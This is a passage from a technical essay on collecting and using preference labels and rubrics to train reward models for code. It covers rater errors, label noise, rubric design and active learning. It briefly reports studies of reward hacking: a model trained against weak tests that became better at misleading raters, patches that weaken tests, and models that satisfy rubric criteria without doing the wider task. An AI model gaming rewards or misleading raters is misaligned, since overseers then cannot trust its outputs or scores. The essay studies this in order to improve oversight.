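### Errors that every rater shares

A majority vote does not remove mistakes that all raters share, as the earlier example of a misleading critic model showed. A reward model can also learn these mistakes because, unlike random slips, they follow a pattern.

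Weak tests cause errors of this kind. A wrong program that passes them will pass every time, so further training never averages the error out. Stronger tests can expose these errors, which makes their effect easier to measure. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained two versions of a small code model on 250 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark. One version was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per problem, while the other had to pass roughly a hundred extra tests per problem.

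The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points but did almost no measurable harm to the trained model. On new problems, the model trained with the stronger tests scored 0.2 points higher, and the data rule out an average gap of more than about 0.75 points. The extra tests were also imperfect. Zhang audited all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and found that only 48% were actually wrong.

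The wrong programs also appeared in samples from the untrained model, and their share did not grow during training. Training seems to have rewarded mistakes the model already made without teaching it new ones. The outcome was worse in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where a model trained on two easy tests per problem became better at misleading raters. Zhang's problems were easier and the runs stopped after 400 steps, so the effect may not stay small with larger models or longer training.

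Shared errors did harm reward models for code in one experiment. *CodeScaler* compared its strict rule, which counts a solution as good only if it passes every test, with a looser one that accepted any solution passing more than 70%. The looser rule produced a worse reward model, both for training a code model and for picking the best of several answers. The paper attributes this to partly correct solutions with hidden faults, which the looser rule labels as good.

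### Two groups of developers and one reward model

A label can also be right for the rater who gave it and wrong for someone else. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, the criterion the rater had in mind or a lapse of attention.

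Given unlimited data and comparisons between all pairs of answers, a Bradley–Terry reward model provably ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the others. The table applies this result to one program with three levels of commenting. Six developers in ten mildly prefer no comments, while the other four maintain unfamiliar code and find the program useless without comments.

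| | No comments | Few comments | Many comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of developers | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Value to 40% of developers | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Average value | 6 | 9 | 8.8 |
| Average share of comparisons won | 60% | 50% | 40% |

The reward model gives the highest score to the version without comments, although that version has the lowest average value. Training against that score would push the code model towards a style that four in ten developers can't use, to gain one point for each of the other six.

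A comparison records which version a developer prefers, but not by how much. If the second group valued the three versions at 8, 9 and 10, every comparison would come out the same, but the version without comments would now have the highest average value, at 9.2. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone. Recovery is possible when the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, as simple carelessness might. But the labels can't show which situation applies, because developers who all preferred fewer comments but chose the wrong version by mistake 40% of the time would produce the same 60–40 splits.

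Raters who know this can influence the result by misreporting their preferences. If the second group claimed to prefer few comments to many, the version with few comments would win 70% of its comparisons and get the highest score. The value of the winning program to that group would then rise from 0 to 9.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, such as a mean and a spread. They tested it on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations in which raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They measured how much of the variation in scores the text explains, and got 0.89 and 0.77 on the two parts but only 0.53 on the combined data. The method had therefore detected the mix of criteria without being told which one raters used for each pair. A developer can use a wide spread to find answers that need checking,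 but can't tell from it whether the cause is differing tastes or rater mistakes.

An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer for 25% of prompts designed to elicit one. Scoring answers by the bottom of the range reduced this to 13% in the better of two versions, with accuracy on helpfulness two points lower.

Adding the project's conventions to the request, as the previous section suggested, also gives them to the reward model, which can then score the same program high for one team and low for another.

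### Training with a known share of wrong labels

The most direct way to measure the harm from label errors is to corrupt some good labels and train on them. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) did this for summaries and dialogue in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They treated a large reward model's preferences as the true ones, trained a small language model by DPO on labels with up to 50% errors, and counted how often its answers beat those of the starting model.

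Up to an error rate of 30%, each additional ten percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45%, but not at 50%, where labels contain no information.

This pattern fits the formula for near-ties. Offsetting a rise in errors from 20% to 30% takes 2.25 times as many labels, and a rise from 30% to 40% takes four times as many. Gao and colleagues also had far more data than most expert projects can afford, with four pairs for each of many thousands of requests. With only a few thousand code pairs, the damage probably begins at a lower error rate.

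*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) measured how label errors affect a reward model trained on HelpSteer2. Replacing a quarter of the grades with random ones lowered the model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, from 84.3% to 80.4%. Replacing half lowered it to 75.7%. A random grade often agrees with the original about which answer is better, so replacing half the grades reverses fewer than a quarter of them. Shifting every grade one step up or down made almost no difference, which suggests that the exact strength of a rater's preference matters much less than its direction.

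The experiment provides little evidence about code. Even when trained on clean labels, the model picked the better program in only 51.5% of RM-Bench's code pairs, and HelpSteer2 contains no programming requests.

The best evidence on code concerns test results rather than preferences. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on MBPP and sometimes reversed every test result for a batch of answers to the same problem. When trained with correct results, the model passed an average of 89.0% of the tests on new problems. That average stayed within one percentage point at error rates up to 20% and within about two at 30%, then dropped substantially at 40%. At the 20% error rate, the 95% interval includes a loss of almost three points.

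Plesner and colleagues show that reversing a whole batch with probability p multiplies the expected training signal by 1 − 2p, the same factor as for preference labels. The signal therefore still points in the right direction on average when p is below 0.5. At a 10% error rate, reversing individual answers or tests did more harm than reversing whole batches, although most of these comparisons had only one or two runs.

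These results probably overstate how many errors a preference dataset can tolerate. The experiment drew new errors each time the model returned to a problem, so they tended to cancel out, but a wrong preference label stays wrong in every pass through the data. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) takes the opposing view and mainly uses wrong reference answers written by language models. Such errors are plausible and permanent, so they resemble a rater's misunderstanding more than a randomly flipped label.

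### Correcting the training loss

If a developer knows the flip rate e, it can change the loss so that flips cancel on average. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for DPO:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss(label as given) − e × loss(label reversed)] / (1 − 2e)

When the loss is averaged over correct and flipped labels, the terms for the wrong label cancel. The terms for the right label add up to (1 − e)² − e² = 1 − 2e, and dividing by 1 − 2e gives them a weight of 1. With e = 0.25, the given label has a weight of 1.5 and the reversed one a weight of −0.5. With e = 0.4, the weights are 3 and −2, so a few labels can have a large effect on the result. The correction removes the bias from flips but can't recover the information lost to them.

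The guide puts most real error rates between 5% and 20%. That seems low for individual judgements of code, where the 2024 study implied an error rate of about 30% for efficiency.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested corrections for label errors on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and about 20,000 general comparisons, flipping up to 30% of the labels. It measured each trained model's win rate against a model trained on the unflipped labels, so 50% would mean full recovery. Ordinary DPO averaged 40.7%, and a version that corrects for the known flip rate averaged 45.3%. Another correction, cDPO, averaged 36.8%, which was worse than no correction.

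The paper's own method estimates how reliable each label is and gives doubtful ones less weight. Its win rate was between 53.4% and 55.1% and did not fall as errors increased. It beat a model trained on clean labels, which suggests that the weighting helps in some way besides undoing the flips, perhaps by reducing the influence of pairs that were already doubtful.

A single flip rate is also unrealistic, because raters make more mistakes on difficult pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) makes this point and estimates that 39% of HH-RLHF's labels are noisy, though that estimate may count unusual tastes as errors. *CleanRM* (2026) proposes training on many noisy labels and a few clean ones. This could suit code, where tests can supply clean labels for correctness.

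### Whether to discard disputed pairs

Many projects drop the pairs on which raters disagree, as the HelpSteer datasets do when grades are too far apart. Some evidence suggests that removing doubtful pairs helps. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) sorted HH-RLHF's pairs by how robust their preferences appeared, and a reward model trained on the robust ones led to better results in reinforcement learning. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the initial set hardly improved the reward model, while adding checked pairs improved it steadily.

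Gao and colleagues found that dropping pairs with a small score difference helped when label errors were concentrated among near-ties, even though the best threshold removed over half the data. It did not help against random flips, which are as common in clear pairs as in near-ties. Very strict thresholds hurt in every case. The filter also used the true scores, which no developer has.

Discarding the split pairs loses information that the developer has already paid for. In the calculation for three raters, those pairs held 14 of the 52 clean labels' worth of information. *Skywork-Reward-V2* puts the cost of its general labels at 10 to 70 cents each, so its developers could afford to be selective, but expert comparisons of code cost many times that.

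Near-ties can also be the most useful pairs to learn from. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that labelling pairs with small predicted score differences worked better, though its labels came from a model and so lacked the errors human raters make when they tire or lose concentration on hard cases.

Another option is to reverse suspicious labels instead of dropping them. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped the labels that contradicted a trained model's predictions, which were 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in a dataset of summaries. DPO then produced a larger improvement than it did with the original labels. This would be risky when raters' tastes differ. If a model has learned the majority's preference about code comments, its predictions will contradict the minority's labels, and reversing those labels would remove the only evidence of the minority's preference.

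Discarding disputed pairs removes much of that evidence too. For code, a developer could first run tests on these pairs and correct any labels that the results contradict. If the dispute is about style, the developer can keep all the votes, so that a two-to-one split counts as a weak preference instead of a certain one.

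## Rubrics, ratings and comparisons as ways of asking

The votes on a disputed pair show how many raters prefer each program, but not whether they disagree about speed, comments or correctness. A developer can find out by asking raters for more than a choice. The table shows what a rater could report about the two functions from the first section, which remove duplicates from a list. Answer A is slow on long lists, and Answer B stops with an error if the items are lists.

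| Format | Example of a rater's answer |
|---|---|
| Overall choice | B |
| Graded preference with a reason | B is slightly better, because it stays fast on long lists |
| Separate scores from 0 to 4 | A: correctness 4, speed 1. B: correctness 3, speed 4 |
| Marked passages | In A, "if x not in result": searches the whole list every time |
| Yes/no criteria | Accepts a list of lists: A yes, B no. Handles 100,000 items within a second: A no, B yes |

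### Scoring each answer or comparing two

Scoring each answer separately takes less work than comparing every pair when a request has many answers, since ten answers need ten scores but form 45 pairs. Scores also show when both answers in a pair are bad. However, a strict rater and a lenient one may give different scores even when they prefer the same program. A coarse scale also produces ties between answers that the rater could have ranked.

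HelpSteer2-Preference contains both ratings and comparisons for the same pairs of general-text answers. Raters first scored each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities, then recorded which answer they preferred, by how much, and why. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the final preference and the difference in helpfulness scores. Among pairs whose answers had equal helpfulness scores, 45.5% still had a consistent preference for one answer. The correlation probably overstates how well the formats agree, because the raters had just scored the answers when they compared them.

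In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 students on a graduate computer science course score and compare the same pairs of chatbot replies at different times and in a different order. A student's direct choice matched the choice implied by the same student's scores in 60% of cases. In 12%, the student chose one reply but scored the other higher, and in the other 28%, one format gave a winner and the other a tie. Two different students comparing the replies directly agreed almost as often, in 59% of cases.

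Dsouza and Kovatchev found that comparisons were no more reliable than scores, although many developers choose comparisons because they expect them to be more reliable. Weighted kappa between students was 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for graded preferences. The pairs that were hard to judge also differed between the formats, since the size of the disagreement on a pair in one format correlated at only 0.2 with its size in the other. The researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined, so raters with detailed guidelines might be more consistent.

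Reward models trained on the two formats also perform about equally well. Wang and colleagues trained several on HelpSteer2-Preference and tested them on RewardBench. The last two rows of the table are for a different kind of model, which reads both answers and writes its verdict as text.

| Labels used in training | Average accuracy | Accuracy on maths and code |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0% | 95.8% |
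| Choices | 91.5% | 97.9% |
| Choices weighted by strength | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Helpfulness scores, then weighted choices | 93.7% | 96.7% |
| Written reasons and choices, verdict as text | 88.1% | 84.9% |
| Choices only, verdict as text | 90.0% | 90.9% |

Scores gave better results than plain choices on average, but worse results on maths and code. Using both improved the average slightly. Training a model to write out the raters' reasons lowered its accuracy, so collecting reasons is mainly useful for learning why raters choose what they do.

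### Reasons and marked passages

Raters who have already studied both answers closely need little extra time to explain their choice. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), raters marked the passages they liked or disliked in two long answers, ticked reasons for each from a prepared list, and then chose the better answer. This took an average of 455 seconds per pair, 9% more than the 419 seconds raters took when they only chose the better answer. The answers were prose about reviews, news, encyclopedia articles and research papers, not code.

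Mokhova and colleagues' results with code seem to contradict this, because their raters needed 40 seconds to make a choice and about ten minutes to write a reason. Raters who chose in 40 seconds probably had to go back and look for reasons that someone who has read for seven minutes already has. A careful comparison of two programs takes about eight minutes, so it is closer to the text study. If the same 9% applied, marking passages would add about 40 seconds per rater. At $100 an hour, three raters cost $39 per pair, and marking would add about $3.

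Marked passages can also produce more training data. CH-Wang and colleagues had a language model rewrite the disliked passages one at a time and treated the versions before and after each edit as a preference pair. Raters disliked an average of 4.7 passages per answer, so one comparison led to about ten pairs. Human judges then compared a small model trained on these pairs with one trained on ordinary comparisons. The model trained on the edit pairs had an Elo rating, a score calculated from wins and losses, 169 points higher, which implies it would win about 73% of the time (95% interval: 51% to 81%). With code, a rewrite can break the program, so a developer would have to test every version before using it.

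Raters in that study agreed moderately on which answer was better (a kappa of 0.47) but hardly at all on which passages to mark. They weren't told to mark every fault, so a rater may have liked an unmarked passage, missed it or not bothered to mention it. Yes/no criteria avoid this ambiguity because every rater answers the same questions.

### From criteria to a score

A rubric is a list of such criteria. Each entry has up to three parts: the criterion itself, a weight for its importance, and the evidence a rater needs before deciding. The score is the weighted share of criteria that the program meets:

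score = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all the weights

Suppose a company's program exports orders to a spreadsheet and crashes when an order has no delivery address. Patch A repairs a shared function that formats addresses. This also fixes the printed delivery notes but requires changes in three other files. Patch B only adds a check to the export code.

| Criterion | Evidence | Weight | Patch A | Patch B |
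|---|---|---|---|---|
| An order without an address exports without a crash | Run the export | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Its address column is empty | Open the spreadsheet | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Delivery notes also work without an address | Print one | 2 | Yes | No |
| Only the export code changes | Read the patch | 1 | No | Yes |

Patch A scores 7/8 and Patch B scores 6/8. If the team considers keeping the change small essential and raises the last weight from 1 to 3, Patch A scores 7/10 and Patch B 8/10, so the preference reverses. Only the two criteria on which the patches differ affect the order. Two raters who agree on all eight verdicts can therefore still prefer different patches if they weight those criteria differently.

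### Criteria from raters' reasons

Developers can base a rubric on the reasons raters have already given. Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark *Trace2Eval* from real requests to coding agents and counted the concerns in people's written explanations for preferring one output over another. Missing or incomplete functions came up in 58.5% of the explanations, whether the program runs in 33.8%, robustness in 26.2% and clarity in 12.3%. Every percentage they list is a multiple of 1/65, so there may have been only 65 explanations.

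Experts turned these concerns into 11 criteria in three groups, which they weighted 50% for accuracy, 35% for code quality and 15% for user experience. They based the weights on how much each fault would matter to a user, not on how often people mentioned it. Raters grade each criterion 0, 1 or 2 instead of yes or no, and a 1 counts as half met. They can judge seven of the criteria from the source code. The other four, such as whether the program runs and whether its interface works, require running the program or looking at its output on screen.

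Shi and colleagues tested the rubric on 56 programs. Two people with at least two years of development experience graded each program independently. A third then read their grades and reasons, inspected the program and set the reference grade.

| Criterion | Kappa between two people | Kappa between model judge and reference |
|---|---|---|
| The program runs | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Interface and interaction | 0.53 | 0.14 |
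| Time and memory use | 0.41 | −0.02 |
| Requested functions are present | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Effort needed for repairs | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Robustness | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Readability | 0.00 | −0.06 |
| Weighted average of all 11 | 0.34 | 0.17 |

People agreed most on whether the program runs, which they could observe directly. Kappa was zero for readability, but this can happen even when raters agree on most programs. If one rater gives all 56 programs a 2 and the other gives 50 of them a 2, they agree on 89% of programs, but chance agreement is also 89%, so kappa is zero. When grades vary this little, kappa can't show whether raters would agree about programs that differ more.

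The same problem affects the evidence for the model judge. Shi and colleagues report that it matched the reference on 93.0% of grades, about the same as people did. But they counted two grades as matching if both were zero or both were above zero, so two judges who rarely give a zero will match most of the time. On exact grades, the weighted kappa with the reference was 0.17 for the model judge and 0.54 for people. This comparison favors people, because the third person saw the first two people's grades before setting the reference.

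### Criteria from the project's code

A rater can't tell from general criteria such as robustness which errors matter in a particular task. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had a language model explore the project and write criteria for one task at a time. The model could read the code and existing tests, but not the correct solution or the hidden tests. It gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 3. The criteria covered four areas: which files change, whether the patch meets the request, whether it avoids tricks such as weakening tests, and how the program will behave when it runs. A second model then judged, without running the code, which criteria a patch met.

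To test the scores, they had two small coding models write 16 patches for each problem in SWE-bench Verified and selected the patch with the highest score.

| How the patch was selected | Problems solved, Qwen3-32B | Problems solved, Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| By tests that a model wrote | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| By a model's direct estimate of correctness | 37.1% | 50.2% |
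| By the rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| By the hidden tests, the best possible result | 51.4% | 65.6% |

Selecting by rubric score achieved more than half of the possible improvement over random selection for both models. Raghavendra and colleagues also examined patches that passed the hidden tests but had low rubric scores. GPT-5 classified 54% of the failed criteria as useful, often because the patch missed the underlying cause of the bug or an unusual input. It classified the other 46% as unhelpful, for example because they demanded a particular fix or repeated another criterion. No human checked these classifications in the reported analysis.

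Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, adapted this method to measure how much of a task a patch completes. The model that writes the rubric works from the project as it was before the change, without its version history. It is given only the number of changed lines in the reference solution, which sets the rubric's approximate length at 8 criteria plus one for every 12 changed lines, up to 60. The instructions require criteria that any correct solution could meet, so a criterion should not prescribe a file or method unless the request does. The judge never sees the criteria's weights, so they can't influence its verdicts.

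On SWE-bench Verified, the researchers scored 7,291 patches by 15 coding systems. Averaged over the 400 problems with both passing and failing patches, a random passing patch scored higher than a random failing patch for the same problem 82.6% of the time, counting ties as half. On 27% of these problems, every passing patch scored above every failing one, while on 9% the scores did no better than guessing. The researchers had used test results from 85 problems to tune the instructions for writing rubrics, but the result on the remaining problems was slightly better, at 83.8%.

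The scores were more reliable for comparing whole systems. Ranking the 15 systems by the average score of their failing patches gave almost the same order as ranking them by the share of problems they solved, with a rank correlation of 0.968. This helps a company choose a coding agent, but preference labels require the right order within each pair.

Both studies checked the scores against tests, which is convincing evidence about correctness, but developers who have tests need the rubric least. Only human judgements could show whether the scores are right for maintainability and other qualities that tests can't measure.

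### Whether a rubric makes raters agree

Direct comparisons of agreement with and without a rubric are rare. Georgia Tech's *Research Explores Fair Grading in Large CS Classes* describes one from a workshop, where 50 teaching assistants first graded two faulty student programs as they saw fit, then regraded them with a rubric that assigned points to parts of the solution. Nimisha Roy, who led the workshop with Rodrigo Borela Valente, said the rubric significantly reduced inconsistencies.

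Several features of the workshop could have produced the same result. Everyone used the rubric in the second round, when they already knew both programs. A live graph showed the spread of grades, so some assistants may have moved their grades towards the average. A points scheme can also reduce the spread by itself. If it reserves 40 points for parts that the program obviously contains, nobody can give a grade below 40, even if the graders disagree as much as before about the rest. A better test would randomly give half the raters a rubric, show both groups the same new pairs, and compare how often raters within each group agree on the overall choice.

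Rubrics don't guarantee agreement. *Improving the Reliability of Grading Written Response Coding Questions* (2026) describes an introductory programming course in which the same two graders used a rubric to mark a given question for all students. Answers were reviewed if the two scores differed by more than 20%, but agreement on two of the questions was still low. The programmers in the Java survey also didn't agree on readability, even with a list of 12 aspects.

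Criteria written for one task may work better than general ones. The criterion "an order without an address exports without a crash" leaves less room for interpretation than "robustness", and it resembles the bug descriptions that raised agreement about critiques in McAleese and colleagues' study. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (2025) reports that people agree poorly about patches unless they share a rubric. A model drafted a rubric for each bug, experts revised it once, and human raters and a model judge used the revised version. The human raters were unanimous on 70.4% of 115 patches. The judge's kappa with the human verdicts was 0.75 on the unanimous patches and 0.57 on all 115.

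Gerek and colleagues note that the judge in that study agreed less with people when it used the unrevised draft of the rubric. Expert revision may have improved the criteria. But the human raters had used the revised rubric, so the judge may also have agreed with them more because it applied the same criteria. Raters who use the same rubric can all overlook what it omits, just as raters who read the same critique can all repeat its mistakes.

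### Missing criteria and unnecessary ones

A program can score well on a rubric despite a fault that makes it useless. Gerek and colleagues describe a patch for the astronomy library Astropy that contained a malformed line, which stopped the code from loading. The patch still scored 0.943 because it met nearly all the criteria and the judge didn't notice the malformed line. A rater who ran the code would have noticed immediately, which is a good reason to specify the evidence for each criterion.

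Other criteria penalise good programs. The human-written reference patches all passed the tests, but they scored only 0.81 on average, and 9% of them scored below 0.5. They did worst on the criteria about which files to change. Some of these patches may have had real shortcomings, but others probably failed criteria that the task didn't require.

The choice of criteria is also partly random. Generating a new rubric for the same task changed a patch's score by about 0.11 on average. Repeating only the judge's verdicts with a fixed rubric changed scores much less, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The scores of the two export patches differed by 0.13, so another list of criteria could easily have produced a different winner. The judge can also be inconsistent between patches. Four patches to the web framework Django made the same change to a setting and nothing else, but three scored 0.76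 and one scored 0.24.

Tests can have the same faults. In another Django task, a program crashed when a user entered an out-of-range year. Nine patches fixed the crash and met every rubric criterion, but none passed the tests, because the tests checked for the exact output "0-0-0", which wasn't in the request. In a third task, a patch passed every test but removed a feature without being asked to. The rubric included that feature, and the patch scored only 0.08, although some of the other criteria it failed were doubtful. A developer can use such conflicts between tests and rubrics to find cases for an expert to check.

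For human raters, an overall choice can serve the same purpose. If a rater prefers Patch B but Patch A scores higher on the rubric, the rater may have misread a criterion, the weights may be wrong, or the rubric may omit something important. The developer can ask the rater about the mismatch and add any missing criterion before other raters use the rubric. Raters should make the overall choice first, so that the rubric doesn't influence it.

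### Disagreements hidden in the weights

A single set of weights can make a score look objective even when people disagree about the priorities behind it. When Trace2Eval's experts gave accuracy 50% and user experience 15%, they decided how many interface faults are as bad as a program that doesn't run. Users and other developers might choose different weights.

Instead of fixing the weights in advance, a developer can estimate them from raters' overall choices. If the weighted criteria replace the reward model's score in the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability of preferring Patch A depends only on the weights of the criteria on which the patches differ:

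P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(weight for delivery notes − weight for a small change)))

These weights are on the scale of Bradley–Terry scores, not from 1 to 3. Suppose 80% of the people who maintain the delivery notes prefer Patch A, but only 40% of other developers do. The difference between the two weights is then ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, for the maintainers and ln(0.4/0.6), or about −0.4, for the others. Pooling equal numbers from the two groups would give 60% and a difference of about 0.4, which describes neither group. Because the raters agree on which criteria each patch meets, the developer can see that they disagree only about priorities.

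One pair reveals only one difference between weights, so this method needs many pairs that differ in various ways. A rubric with 11 criteria may require hundreds of expert choices from each group to estimate the weights precisely. TRACE, which a later section describes, also extracts the criteria themselves from past choices.

### Models that learn to satisfy the list

If a developer uses a rubric score as a reward, the coding model may improve on the listed criteria without becoming more useful. Shi and colleagues observed part of this process with a system that turned low rubric grades into instructions for improving a program, had the same coding model revise it, and graded the new version with the same rubric. Scores rose by an average of 10.05 percentage points across 19 combinations of model and coding tool.

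Some of the improvements were real. One program had a working server but only a placeholder for its web pages. After the feedback, the model added forms and navigation, and browser recordings showed that they worked. The feedback also raised scores more than repeating the original request without it, which added only about 4.3 points on average.

The same results suggest that a published list can quickly stop distinguishing good models from weaker ones. With the coding tool Claude Code, DeepSeek-V4-Pro initially scored 76.9 and Fable 5 scored 92.4. After one round of feedback they scored 96.1 and 97.4, so the gap fell from 15.5 points to 1.3. DeepSeek-V4-Pro may have caught up, or both models may have fixed most of what the rubric measures while other differences remained. Grades from the same rubric can't show which is true, and a comparison by raters who haven't seen the list would be a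 better check.

That experiment involved one revision of each program and no further training. Reinforcement learning would optimize harder against the criteria, as it did against the two easy tests in Wen and colleagues' experiment. A developer can keep some criteria out of the reward and measure them separately. If scores on the rewarded criteria keep rising while scores on the held-out ones stay flat or fall, the model is learning to meet the rewarded criteria rather than to do the wider task.

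### Expert time and reuse

Models write and apply rubrics very cheaply. For Gerek and colleagues, a typical rubric cost $0.25 and each judgement of a patch half a cent. Expert time costs far more, but a developer can spread it over every program to which the rubric applies. The number of human judgements needed to repay the time is

time to prepare the rubric / time saved per judgement

Under the earlier assumption, a rater needs 40 minutes to understand a problem in a large project and 10 minutes for each of two solutions. If an expert also needs 40 minutes to understand the problem and then 20 minutes to write the rubric, the rubric takes an hour and costs $100. If it explained the problem well enough to save each rater 20 minutes, it would recover that cost after three raters had judged a single pair. If it saved each rater only 5 minutes, it would take 12 raters. The rubric saves less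 time on further pairs from the same problem if the same raters judge them, because they already understand the problem.

A general rubric, such as the one in *Trace2Eval*, applies to many problems but takes more work to develop. If the three graders each spent 30 minutes on each of the 56 programs, one complete round took 84 hours, which would cost $8,400 at $100 an hour. Spread over 1,000 pairs, this adds $8.40 to the cost of each pair. Extra rounds of revision would raise the cost.

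Raters also need time to fill in the rubric. Ten criteria for two programs require 20 verdicts from each rater. At 15 seconds per verdict, that adds five minutes per rater, or $25 per pair for three raters. This is a large addition to the $39 cost of comparing two short exercises, and any saving in reading time is unlikely to offset it. For such pairs, an overall choice with a short reason is usually better value, and the developer can reserve full rubrics for large tasks or pairs on which the first raters disagree.

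## Choosing which pairs to label

A language model can write programs much faster than raters can compare them. Eight answers to each of 1,000 requests form 28,000 possible pairs, and labelling them all would cost about $1.1 million at the $39 per pair calculated earlier for short exercises. Many of those labels would barely improve the reward model, because it can already predict them or because the two programs are almost identical. Active learning is meant to avoid this waste by using the current model to choose which examples to label next.

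### The active-learning loop

For preference pairs, the loop has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to each request in a batch and list the possible pairs.
2. Rank the pairs with a selection rule, a formula that estimates how much each label would teach.
3. Have raters label the pairs at the top of the ranking.
4. Refit the reward model on all the labels so far, then return to the first step.

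*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) runs this loop with answers from 30 open models and a large language model in place of the raters. In the version in *CoAct* (2026), the labels train the same model that writes the answers, so each round compares answers from an updated model.

Developers usually select pairs in batches, because refitting the model after every label would make raters wait. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, refit after every 50 labels in their main experiment. Larger batches require fewer refits, but the developer has to choose the whole batch before learning from any of its labels.

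The selected pairs are unusual by design, so a reward model's accuracy on them is a poor guide to its accuracy on ordinary requests. The developer therefore needs a separate test set of pairs chosen at random.

### Choosing requests, answers and raters

A developer can choose which requests to use, which two answers to compare, and who compares them. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) test the first two choices separately on text about films. To test the choice of requests, they generate two answers to each of 1,000 requests and select 175 of these pairs. To test the choice of answers, they generate eight answers to each of 175 requests and select one of the 28 possible pairs per request.

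With code, the choice of requests determines which languages and tasks the reward model learns about. After hundreds of Python puzzles and ten database queries, it probably has more to learn from another query than from another puzzle. The choice of answers determines what difference the rater sees. Comparing the answers that the model is most likely to write did badly in Han and colleagues' simulations and hardly improved with more labels.

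Liu and colleagues describe rules that choose the pair and the rater together, based on the reliability parameter β from the first section. If P is the probability that a rater picks the first answer, one label from that rater contains this much information about the score difference:

β² × P × (1 − P)

| True score difference | Rater with β = 0.5 | Rater with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
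| 3 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

On a near-tie, one label from the reliable rater is worth 16 of the other rater's, but on the clear pair it is worth only about a quarter of one of the other rater's. This is because a rater who almost always picks the better program reveals very little about how much better it is. If only a few raters are highly reliable, the developer should give them the near-ties.

Liu and colleagues point out that most of these methods assume a rater is equally reliable on every subject. This is unrealistic for code. The programmers in the 2024 timing study judged correctness fairly well but usually saw no difference between a vulnerable program and a safe one. Liu and colleagues also describe models in which reliability varies with the type of request, so a developer could send security pairs to one rater and user-interface pairs to another. *CoAct* extends the choice of rater to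 machines by having a model label some of the pairs.

### Uncertainty, disagreement and information gain

The simplest selection rule looks for pairs whose labels the reward model can't predict. If p is the predicted probability that a rater prefers answer A, the uncertainty about the label is its entropy:

H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0 when the model is certain. A single reward model is enough to calculate it.

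Other rules also need a measure of how firmly the existing labels support the prediction. One way to get it is to train an ensemble, a group of reward models that differ in, for example, their random starting values. Melikidze and colleagues reduce the computation by training several small networks on top of one language model whose parameters stay fixed. Cercola and colleagues instead use a single model and estimate how far the parameters in its last layer could change without making the model fit the labels much worse. This layer has only about 512 parameters, so the calculation is fast.

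The disagreement rule selects the pairs on which the ensemble's predictions vary most. Expected information gain is more exact:

gain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) shows that this difference equals how much one label is expected to reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. Calculating that reduction directly would require updating the model for every candidate pair and every possible label, whereas calculating the difference requires only the predictions the ensemble has already made.

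Suppose an ensemble has four members, and a developer is considering three pairs for labelling. In the first, the programs differ only in how many comments they have. In the second, one program uses a library that appears in few labelled pairs. In the third, one program works and the other doesn't compile.

| Pair | Predicted probability that a rater prefers A | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Information gain |
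|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar library | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Does not compile | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

All four members predict that raters will split evenly on comments, so neither label would be evidence for one member over another. On the library, two members predict that raters will prefer A and two predict that they will prefer B. If the rater chooses A, the probability that the first two are right rises from 50% to 90%. The uncertainty about which two are right then falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53 bits.

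Entropy gives the first two pairs the same rank because it doesn't distinguish between a model that hasn't learned the answer and a question on which raters disagree. Houlsby and colleagues note that entropy-based rules can keep selecting examples whose labels are highly uncertain. With code, such a rule could spend much of the budget on comments, where the experts in Mokhova and colleagues' study disagreed about as much as if they had graded at random.

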